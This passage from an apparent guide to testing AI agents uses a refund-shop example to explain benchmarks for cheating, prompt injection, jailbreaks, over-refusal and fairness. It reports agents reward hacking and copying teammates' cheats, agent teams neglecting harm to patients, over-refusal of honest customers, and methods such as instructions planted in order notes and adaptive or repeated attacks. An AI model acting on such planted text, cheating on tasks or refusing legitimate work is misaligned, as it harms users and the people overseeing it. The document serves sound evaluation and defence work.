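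Small differences near the top mean much less. According to Faisal, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each rate is also an average over scenarios, so an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 can get the same 4% as one that cheats occasionally in all 25.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but outsiders can't check whether every scenario is a fair test of cheating.

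Testers can make cheating easier to count by planting a shortcut whose use leaves a clear trace. Efroni (2026) did this for command-line and coding tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, because human inspection and LLM judges can be unreliable at spotting cheats. The refund shop could add a working "skip verification" option to its test copy of "issue refund", with a rule that only supervisors may use it. Software could then count every run in which the agent used the option. This count would miss other shortcuts, so the shop would still need to read some trajectories to look for them.

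### Why teams of agents check less

A shop might handle refunds with a team of agents, one to look up orders, one to verify customers and one to issue payments. Good test results for a single agent don't guarantee that such a team will be safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model and found that the teams usually did worse on safety.

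In their main experiment, teams of agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers chose the numbers so that no program could do both, and measured which goal the agents sacrificed. Each team had eight coding agents and a manager agent that divided the work into eight parts.

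With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Claude models, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the agent team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how safe its agent team will be from the model's single-agent score, or from the same team's score on another task.

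The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent sticks to its own part of the job and none takes responsibility for the whole. They used another language model to check the records for signs of this. Teams running Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than single agents did. They also noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did.

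Across models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap shrank to 17 points when the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program and noticed harm. It fell to 4 points when they also accounted for whether any agent had tried to fix the harm. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what agents do after they notice something wrong.

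This evidence is limited because the model that read the records had been given the outcome of each run. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the outcome may still have influenced where it looked. On the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Letting the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some teams. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and also to have one coding agent check the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. For the refund shop, this suggests making one agent responsible for the whole refund and testing the full team with that agent in place.

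Agents that can read each other's work may copy each other's violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

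For agents that share a log or memory, the rule of 300 clean runs doesn't work, because one violation can lead to many more. The shop would have to count each group of connected agents as a single run. It should also start some tests with a violation already in the shared record, to see whether the agents copy it.

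## Testing harmful requests and planted instructions

So far, nobody has tried to make the refund agent misbehave. A dishonest customer might ask it to file false damage claims on other people's orders. A fraudster might also hide an instruction in an order note, which the agent reads while helping an honest customer. This second attack is called a *prompt injection*.

The two attacks need separate tests because they call for different responses. The agent should refuse to file the false claims. It should ignore the planted instruction but still give the honest customer a refund. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first test but fail the second, because the customer wouldn't get the refund.

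| | Harmful request | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who wrote text the agent reads |
| Right result | The agent does no part of the harmful task | The agent finishes the user's task and nothing else |
| Main measures | Refusal rate, harm score | Attack success rate, useful work under attack |
| Comparison | A harmless version of the request | The same task without the planted text |

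### Harmful requests

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), one of the usual measures for harmful requests, contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Each task has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first. The tools are harmless imitations, so no real emails are sent, for example.

Each task has a list of conditions, such as calling the right tools in the right order. The *harm score* is the share of these conditions that the agent meets. Software checks most of them, and an LLM judge answers only narrow questions, such as whether an email is about the requested topic. Another judge looks for refusals in all of the agent's messages, because an agent sometimes refuses only after making several tool calls.

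Testers need both measures, because an agent can get a low harm score by refusing or by being bad at the work. Take two invented agents, and suppose that a refused task scores zero:

| | Tasks refused | Harm score on the other tasks | Overall harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent J | 75% | 80% | 20% |
| Agent K | 0% | 20% | 20% |

If both agents learned to complete every task they attempt but refused as often as before, agent J's harm score would rise to 25% and agent K's to 100%. A shop that looked only at the overall score wouldn't discover this difference until after a model upgrade.

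AgentHarm also includes a harmless version of each task. For example, the harmless version of ordering a fake passport is reporting a lost one. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the malicious tasks and had a harm score of 13.5%. With a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get a model past its refusals, the refusal rate fell to 16.7% and the harm score rose to 68.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, the model scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak had not made it less capable.

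Those models are long out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when a user asks an agent to help with fraud or a violent attack. Each company uses its own tests, so these results can't show which company's models are safer.

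### Planted instructions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for testing prompt injection that later tests followed. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, team chat, travel and banking) and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. The planted instructions appear where an outsider could have written them, such as in the body of an email.

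Software checks the final state twice, once for the user's task and once for the attacker's goal. The team avoided LLM judges here because a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker.
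- *Attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose the refund agent gets 90% of refunds right when nobody attacks it. The shop then runs 100 test cases with planted instructions:

| | Refund correct | Refund wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal not reached | 70 | 15 |
| Attacker's goal reached | 10 | 5 |

The attack success rate is 15%, and utility under attack is 70%. In another 15 cases, the attacker gained nothing but the customer still didn't get the right refund, and the attack success rate doesn't include these cases.

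A model that resists attacks better can still lose more of its useful work under attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 8.4% of runs against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini. But Haiku's useful work fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 77.5% to 62.6%. The measured attack success rate also depended on the scoring method. Averaged over all models, it was 19.6% with an LLM judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

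Incompetence can look like resistance here as well. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), testers using AgentDojo, which now has over 900 test cases, check for this by also giving the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do it even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance. Testers can also count partial progress, as the web benchmark WASP does by separating attacks that make some progress from those that reach their goal (*Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, 2026).

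### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

An attack success rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

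The attack success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the required conditions in only about half of those. The rate depends even more on whether it is calculated per attempt or per scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so the low rate per attempt doesn't mean the model was safe in nearly every situation. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

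The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester using only the Qwen attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though people had already attacked it successfully in 13 scenarios.

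A fixed set therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker with the same access could achieve, because an agent that resists every attack in the set may still be vulnerable to others. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that it's extremely easy to build a defence that stops specific known attacks and little else. They recommend adaptive attacks, in which the tester studies the defence and changes the attack to get round it. In their own tests, they sometimes try several attacks on each case and count the case as a success for the attacker if any of them works.

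Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. This is reasonable for the average attempt, but a skilled attacker who keeps trying could still succeed much more often than the average rate, which includes attempts by beginners.

#### Persistence

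An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached that level by about the eighth, so some cases were evidently much easier to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the environment and the number of attempts.

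Newer models resist planted instructions much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the same arithmetic as for clean safety runs, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks like those Anthropic tried.

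An attack's success also depends on how it reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. Testing the refund agent only through its chat window would miss attacks planted in the order notes.

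### What over-refusal costs

*Over-refusal* is refusing harmless requests. Even a low rate can be expensive, because most customers are honest. Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 requests are malicious, and the agent refuses 99% of the malicious ones and 2% of the honest ones. It refuses 99 malicious requests and 1,998 honest ones, so about 95% of the requests it refuses are honest. If staff review each of those 1,998 refusals for $4, the reviews cost nearly $8,000, not counting the cost of customers who give up.

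The harmless versions of the tasks in AgentHarm let testers measure this directly. A tester should always report refusal rates for both versions, since a developer can easily improve one while making the other worse. In June 2026, Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures.

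Safeguards outside the model can also interfere with harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model and sometimes catch harmless ones. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes justified interventions, so it isn't an over-refusal rate.

An agent can also be too suspicious of outside text. A courier's note asking the shop to confirm a delivery address is an instruction from a third party, and the agent should probably follow it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes helpful third-party instructions like this. An agent that ignored everything outsiders wrote would resist every attack but do badly on these tasks.

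### The international joint testing exercise

Government testers from eight countries and the European Commission ran into many of these problems in a joint exercise to test agents. The findings came out in July 2025 and the full report in January 2026. The main aim was to improve test methods, not to rank models, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

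#### Leaks and fraud in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language, many from AgentHarm, AgentDojo and similar benchmarks. The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two unnamed models acted as agents, and human annotators decided whether each run passed.

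Model A, the larger one, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary chat, the highest pass rates were about 99%, though the models and tasks were different.

Agents sometimes failed without behaving unsafely. On malicious requests, only an outright refusal counted as a pass. With planted instructions, an agent also failed if it refused the user's harmless task. A third group of tasks contained a hidden danger, such as a password in a file of tweets to post, and an agent could fail these because it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of benign tasks ended in this kind of technical failure. Some passes were also doubtful, because agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as ordinary text, apparently without recognising it as an instruction. The testers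 concluded that separate pass rates for each kind of task are more meaningful than one overall figure.

Translation caused further errors. A name in a task must match the name in the tools, so translating only one can make a tool call fail. The testers started mostly with machine translation and found that people had to check the result, especially for code. They also recommend adapting names and places to the culture.

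Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, at about 40%, but only model A showed this difference. With 156 tasks, each run once, a pass rate near 40% is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way. Most small differences between languages therefore can't show that safeguards are weaker in one of them.

Two other models judged the same runs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and were usually more lenient. In some runs, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a judge checked only in English may be much worse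 in other languages.

#### Hacking tasks and run settings

The cybersecurity strand measured agents' hacking ability rather than whether they refused. Two open models, E and F, attempted 40 difficult hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. The testers ran each task ten times, then changed one setting at a time. These settings matter for safety because a badly configured test can make a capable agent look harmless.

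- **Temperature:** Higher settings lowered model E's success rate but did not affect model F's. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test.
- **Length limit:** Model E reached the limit on text in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit solved almost no more tasks. Model F usually gave up long before. A tester should raise the limit until success stops improving, since a stronger model might use the extra room.
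- **Number of runs:** Uncertainty fell over the first five runs and then levelled off. On InterCode, model E solved 49% of the tasks in some runs but not others, and model F 57%. The strand on leaks and fraud ran every task only once, so its results for individual tasks deserve little trust.
- **Faulty environments:** The models met technical faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

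### Should attacks count towards reliability?

Rabanser's team don't count attacks as part of reliability, while Pan, Hong and Xie do. The case for leaving them out is that a reliability score should predict how an agent will do under similar conditions. Attacks make that harder because attackers repeat whatever works, whereas database timeouts don't become more common when an agent handles them badly. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly. If attacks counted, a newly published attack could also lower an agent's reliability score overnight, even though the agent hadn't changed.

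An agent that reads outside text will encounter planted instructions in ordinary use. A customer who doesn't get a refund is no better off if the cause was an attack rather than a timeout. A reliability score from attack-free tests may therefore reflect conditions that won't last long.

Utility under attack fits with the other reliability results, because it measures whether the agent still does its job when something goes wrong. Attack success rate belongs with the safety results, along with the number of attempts and what the attackers knew. An attack success rate of zero should be interpreted cautiously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, about its alignment tests, that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

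Suppose ten order notes a month contain planted instructions, and each has a 2% chance of working. The shop might expect one successful attack every five months. But a fraudster who finds a note that works could put it on hundreds of orders the next day. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for defences in the surrounding system as well as in the model. For example, the shop could use a refund tool that can only send money to the card that paid for the order, whatever the agent has read.

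## Choosing what fair treatment means for a tool-using agent

The refund agent could pass every test described so far and still treat one group of customers worse than another. To test for this, the shop must first decide what equal treatment means. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions, mostly for *classifiers*, programs that sort people into categories such as "will repay the loan" and "will not". Some of these definitions conflict, and they are harder to apply to agents, because an agent asks questions, requires checks and calls tools before deciding.

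Researchers use the word "fairness" loosely. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2026), a review of research on teams of agents, found three overlapping meanings: less bias, compliance with legal and ethical principles, and fair dealings between the agents.

### Four definitions

Let $A$ be a customer's group, $Y$ whether the claim is valid under the shop's rules (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $\hat Y$ whether the agent pays the refund.

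*Demographic parity* requires the same refund rate in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=2).$$

If the agent refunds 70% of claims from younger customers, it must refund 70% of claims from older ones, whether or not the claims are valid.

*Equalised odds* does take validity into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require equal refund rates among valid claims and equal refund rates among invalid ones:

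$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=2,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

Their weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to valid claims. A customer whose kettle really arrived cracked must have the same chance of a refund in either group.

*Individual fairness* compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require similar people to have similar chances of each outcome. If $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for customer $x$, then for every pair of customers

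$$D\bigl(M(x),M(x')\bigr)\le d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ measures how different the two customers are for the task at hand, and $D$ how different their chances are. When the only outcomes are refund and no refund, $D$ can simply be the difference between the two refund probabilities. Suppose the shop sets $d = 0.05$ for two customers with the same item, price and delivery date, one of whom sent a slightly blurrier photo. Refund probabilities of 92% and 80% would then be unfair.

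This definition suits agents well because it allows for decisions that vary from run to run. The hard part is choosing $d$. Dwork and colleagues want $d$ to be public, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a customer if its distribution would be the same had that customer belonged to another group. Everything that group membership causes must change along with it, so the tester needs a causal model of what affects what.

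In one example, a car insurer sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively. The insurer charges people of that race more for no good reason, even if it never looks at race.

Something similar could happen at the shop if the agent distrusts customers with many earlier claims and one ethnic group lives mostly in a district with a careless courier. Those customers receive more broken goods, so they have made more claims. Changing the name on an order doesn't change the claim history, so the agent makes the same decision and passes a name-swap test. But it fails under the causal definition, because the same customer might have lived elsewhere and made fewer claims if they had belonged to another ethnic group.

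Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, therefore do not claim that their name swaps test Kusner's definition. A weakness of the causal version is that nobody can observe where the customer would have lived. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that testers must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare and how close those are to the real one.

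### Why equal refund rates and equal error rates conflict

Suppose each group makes 100 claims. Because of the careless courier, 80 of group 1's claims are valid but only 50 of group 2's. A group's *base rate* is the share of its claims that are valid. The table compares an agent that makes no mistakes with one that the shop requires to pay 65 refunds in each group.

| | Group 1 (80 valid) | Group 2 (50 valid) |
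|---|---|---|
| **Agent without mistakes:** refunds paid | 80 | 50 |
| Valid claims refused | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid claims paid | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent with equal refund rates:** refunds paid | 65 | 65 |
| Valid claims refused | 15 | 0 |
| Invalid claims paid | 0 | 15 |

The perfect agent satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. The other agent achieves parity only by refusing 15 honest customers in one group and paying 15 invalid claims in the other.

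A little algebra shows that better engineering can't remove the conflict. If the agent pays a share $t$ of valid claims and a share $f$ of invalid ones, its refund rate in a group with base rate $b$ is

$$bt+(1-b)f = f+b(t-f).$$

Equalised odds requires the agent to refund the same share of valid claims, $t$, in both groups, and the same share of invalid claims, $f$. If the proportion of claims that are valid, $b$, differs between the groups, their overall refund rates can be equal only when $t=f$, which means that the agent refunds invalid claims as often as valid ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) gives the corresponding result for risk scores.

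A third reasonable demand, that refunds be justified equally often in both groups, also fails. Suppose $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ in both groups. Group 1 then receives 72 correct refunds and 2 wrong ones, and group 2 receives 45 correct and 5 wrong. This means 97% of refunds in group 1 are justified but only 90% in group 2, so staff who audit refunds would find more mistakes in group 2 even though the agent's error rates are identical.

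An agent can also satisfy parity while treating people badly. Hardt and colleagues describe a lender that accepts the same proportion of applicants from two groups, but chooses qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other. The refund agent could similarly satisfy parity by paying exactly the 50 valid claims in group 2 and a random 50 claims in group 1. On average, it would refuse 40 valid claims in group 1 and pay 10 invalid ones.

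For refunds, equal opportunity seems the best main measure, because the worst harm is refusing somebody who is owed money. The refund rate for invalid claims is also worth checking, since an agent that is lenient with only one group is unfair too. Parity is still useful as a warning, because a gap in refund rates gives the shop a reason to find out whether the base rates differ. These measures can't explain the gap, though, because Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes, and perhaps different intuitive judgements about what is fair, can produce identical statistics for group, decision and correct answer.

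### Who is affected

The refund agent usually makes decisions about its own user, but in many other uses the agent's decisions affect someone else. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who asks an agent to rank candidates for a software job. The recruiter is the user, but the applicants could miss out on the job. Varying the recruiter's name would not test whether the agent ranks the applicants fairly, which matters most here.

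An agent's output can affect someone who never interacts with it. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests models that grade the calls of human customer-service workers. Some tests change the worker's name or add dialect markers, and the grade should stay the same. Others label the customer as angry or as a VIP, since a worker shouldn't get a lower grade because a caller was difficult.

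Suppliers can be affected too. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) discusses a user who asks for coffee shops in San Francisco. Fairness to the shops could mean that each gets a reasonable share of the recommendations. If the user instead asks how coffee beans are roasted, the model may answer with information from websites without sending them any visitors, which leaves no exposure to divide among them. The same question of fairness applies to the companies an agent passes over when it picks a tool or a seller for the user.

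These interests can conflict. If the shop sells goods for small merchants who bear the cost of refunds, believing every customer benefits customers at the merchants' expense. Anyone who claims that an agent is fair therefore has to specify which people that fairness protects.

### What counts as the outcome

A classifier produces a decision or a score, but an agent also puts people through a process. Morla and colleagues record whether the agent asks for more information before deciding, and treat differences between groups in these requests as a possible disparity. A test of the refund agent would also compare identity checks, the number of messages, waiting time and hand-overs to staff across groups.

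Extra steps can prevent people from getting refunds even when the agent never refuses them. Suppose 1,000 customers in each group start a valid claim, and the agent pays 90% of those who finish the conversation. Repeated identity checks make 20 customers in group 1 give up, and 120 in group 2. The groups have equal refund rates among completed claims, but the agent has paid 88% of all claims in group 1 and 79% in group 2. The shop should therefore include everyone who started a claim when it compares refund rates.

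Tone is harder to assess. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) put 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each request began with a statement such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", and these statements covered eight combinations of age, sex and origin. Neither model refused any request, so a test of access alone would have found both models fair.

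The wording of the advice did differ, with GPT-4 using more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women. The averages were 0.73 and 0.40, a medium-sized difference by the usual statistical convention. The paper defines these figures as hedges per 100 words, but every average it reports is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so they look like average counts per answer, taken over 30 answers. If so, the two groups' answers differ by ten hedging words in total.

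The reported differences are weak evidence of a real gap. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on each measure, reported the largest differences and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also generated only one answer per prompt, so random variation between runs could explain some of the differences. They call their findings exploratory, and both models they tested are old. The study's design is more useful than its results because it shows how to test for unequal service after finding equal access.

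When people use an agent repeatedly, their average outcome over time also matters. Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.interconnect*, distinguish *equal treatment* in one interaction from *equal impact*, which requires people who are alike in the relevant ways to reach the same long-run average over many interactions, wherever they started. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer once and stores a note that triggers extra checks on each later claim, that single mistake can affect the customer for years. The shop can test for this by running ten valid claims in a row without clearing the agent's memory.

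### When there is no correct answer

Equalised odds requires the tester to know which claims are valid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that reliable information about this is not always available, and that demographic parity doesn't need it.

Prepared tests have an advantage here because the shop writes the answer key, so it knows that the kettle arrived cracked. In live use it often can't know, and a claim the agent refuses may never be investigated.

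Past decisions are a risky substitute for correct answers because they can contain the bias the test is meant to find. Kusner and colleagues give the example of predicting crime from arrest records. Heavier policing produces more arrests in some districts, and a person without an arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught. If the shop's staff used to refuse valid claims from one group more often, an agent that reproduced their decisions perfectly would satisfy equalised odds measured against those decisions.

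Some decisions have no correct answer. For instance, the shop may let the agent make goodwill payments after the 30-day refund period, and reasonable people would disagree about who deserves one. The shop can still test for individual fairness by checking that customers in the same circumstances have the same chance of a payment. This test shows whether the agent is even-handed but not whether its decisions are right, so an agent that refused everybody would pass.

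### How group membership reaches the agent

The simplest rule, called *fairness through unawareness*, would be never to tell the agent which group a customer belongs to. Hardt and colleagues consider it ineffective because other information often predicts the customer's group.

Companies still defend their decisions by saying that they don't consider traits such as gender. Anthis and colleagues describe married couples who found that Apple Card had given each wife a much lower credit limit than her husband. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. That reply doesn't rule out using other information that differs between men and women.

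Language models make unawareness even less realistic. The refund agent sees customers' names, addresses and writing styles. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which chatbots easily inferred personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles. Removing every clue to these characteristics would also remove information the agent needs, such as the name it must verify.

Storing information about users can also lead an agent to treat them unfairly. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, with and without a stored profile of the user. The profile significantly changed performance in 11 of them, nearly always for the worse, and the models showed demographic biases. The paper recommends that before adding user memory to a system, developers check for accuracy gaps between groups on tasks where the profile should make no difference.

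The agent can also pick up the attribute from a record it retrieves. A staff note that a customer "was hard to understand on the phone" may both reveal an accent and suggest unreliability. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues warn that a biased retrieval result can influence later tool calls in ways that are hard to trace to one component. The shop should therefore test the signal separately in the name, the memory and the order notes, since varying only the name would test just one of the three routes.

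### Tools that work worse for one group

An agent can follow its rules and still produce unfair results. Suppose the "verify identity" tool wrongly rejects 2% of genuine customers in group 1 and 10% in group 2, perhaps because it handles double surnames badly. Given the information it has, the agent is correct to refuse to pay anyone who fails the check, but genuine customers in group 2 are five times as likely to fail at this step. The shop therefore has to compare the refund with what the customer was really owed, not with what the tool returned.

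In *DUCX*, a study of agents that answer questions about chest X-rays, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) argue that fairness in agents is not a direct extension of fairness in single models. An agent may use a tool that is less accurate for one group, choose different sequences of tools for different groups, or write up its answers differently depending on the group. Final accuracy alone can't show which of these happened.

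Checking each tool separately isn't enough either, because tools that look fair individually can be unfair in combination. Suppose the identity check and a fraud filter each pass 90% of genuine customers in both groups. In group 1, the same customers fail both checks, so 90% pass both. In group 2, different customers fail each one, so only 80% pass both.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if a step satisfies individual fairness, any later step that works only from its output preserves that fairness. For example, a payment tool that receives only "approved" or "refused" can't add discrimination. An agent's later steps usually reread the whole conversation, including the customer's name, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

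### Differences that are right

Identical treatment can be unfair. If the refund agent asks every customer for a photo of the damage, a blind customer may need another way to prove the claim. A customer who writes in Korean should get an answer in Korean, and a deaf customer shouldn't have to verify anything by phone. Serving these customers may take more steps or more time, so a test that required both to be equal for all customers would wrongly classify good service as discrimination.

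Anthis and colleagues similarly argue that sex and pregnancy may be essential to a medical decision, although a lender should ignore them. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also requires a model to behave the same for different identities only where identity is irrelevant to the interaction.

The shop therefore needs one kind of test to check that treatment stays the same when a detail that should not matter changes, and another to check that treatment changes when a customer states a need. An agent that ignored every request for support could do very well on the first kind, so that kind is not enough on its own.

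The shop should also write its list of permitted differences before it sees any results. Otherwise it could explain away almost any gap afterwards.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair at all?

Anthis and colleagues argue that fairness definitions designed for single-purpose classifiers can't make a general-purpose model fair. Withholding sensitive attributes from the model ("unawareness") fails because the text that models learn from is full of information about people. Fairness to suppliers loses its usual meaning when a model replaces their websites. Combining fair components also doesn't guarantee a fair system.

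Anthis and colleagues' broadest argument is about how many uses a language model has. A bank's lending model makes one kind of decision for a known population, while a language model may rank job applicants, edit emails and summarise medical notes for people in many countries. The relevant groups and justified distinctions differ with each use. Removing information about gender, for example, may help with lending but harm medical advice. They also cite a proof that no useful model can be fair across every population it might serve.

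Failing to satisfy unawareness matters little, because it was a poor definition of fairness to begin with. In the red-car example, an insurer that ignores race and prices by colour is unfair, while one that includes race in a simple linear model can correct for the colour preference. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their analysis mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problems, so "impossible" is too strong for some of what they show.

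The argument from many uses is convincing when applied to the claim that a *model* is fair, but a claim about one deployment is much narrower. The shop knows which decision its agent makes, which rules apply and roughly who its customers are. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations tied to specific uses and harms. Morla and colleagues take that approach with separate tests for hiring, lending and medical triage.

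Limiting an agent to one use doesn't remove every fairness problem. The refund agent still sees names, and its tools can still produce unfair results in combination. Its customers may also change, such as when the shop starts selling in another country. But the shop can test for each of these problems, whereas nobody can test for them across all possible uses of a model. The shop shouldn't accept a model developer's general fairness score in place of its own tests.

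### Questionnaires and behaviour

Many of those general scores come from questionnaires. BBQ, a widely used one, asks questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Tang and colleagues gave BBQ and another questionnaire to 13 models in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed only in how the answer choices looked and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons.

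For a typical combination of model and category, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. The rest was variation between repeated runs, so these percentages don't compare the effect of format with real differences between models. But the effect was large enough relative to those differences that changing the format could move a model from one end of a ranking to the other.

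The paper also reports that one model's scores on physical appearance were 0.122 at its most biased and −0.002 at its fairest, on a scale from −1 to 1. It describes the first as 57 times the second, which makes the difference sound worse than it is because the fairest score is so close to zero.

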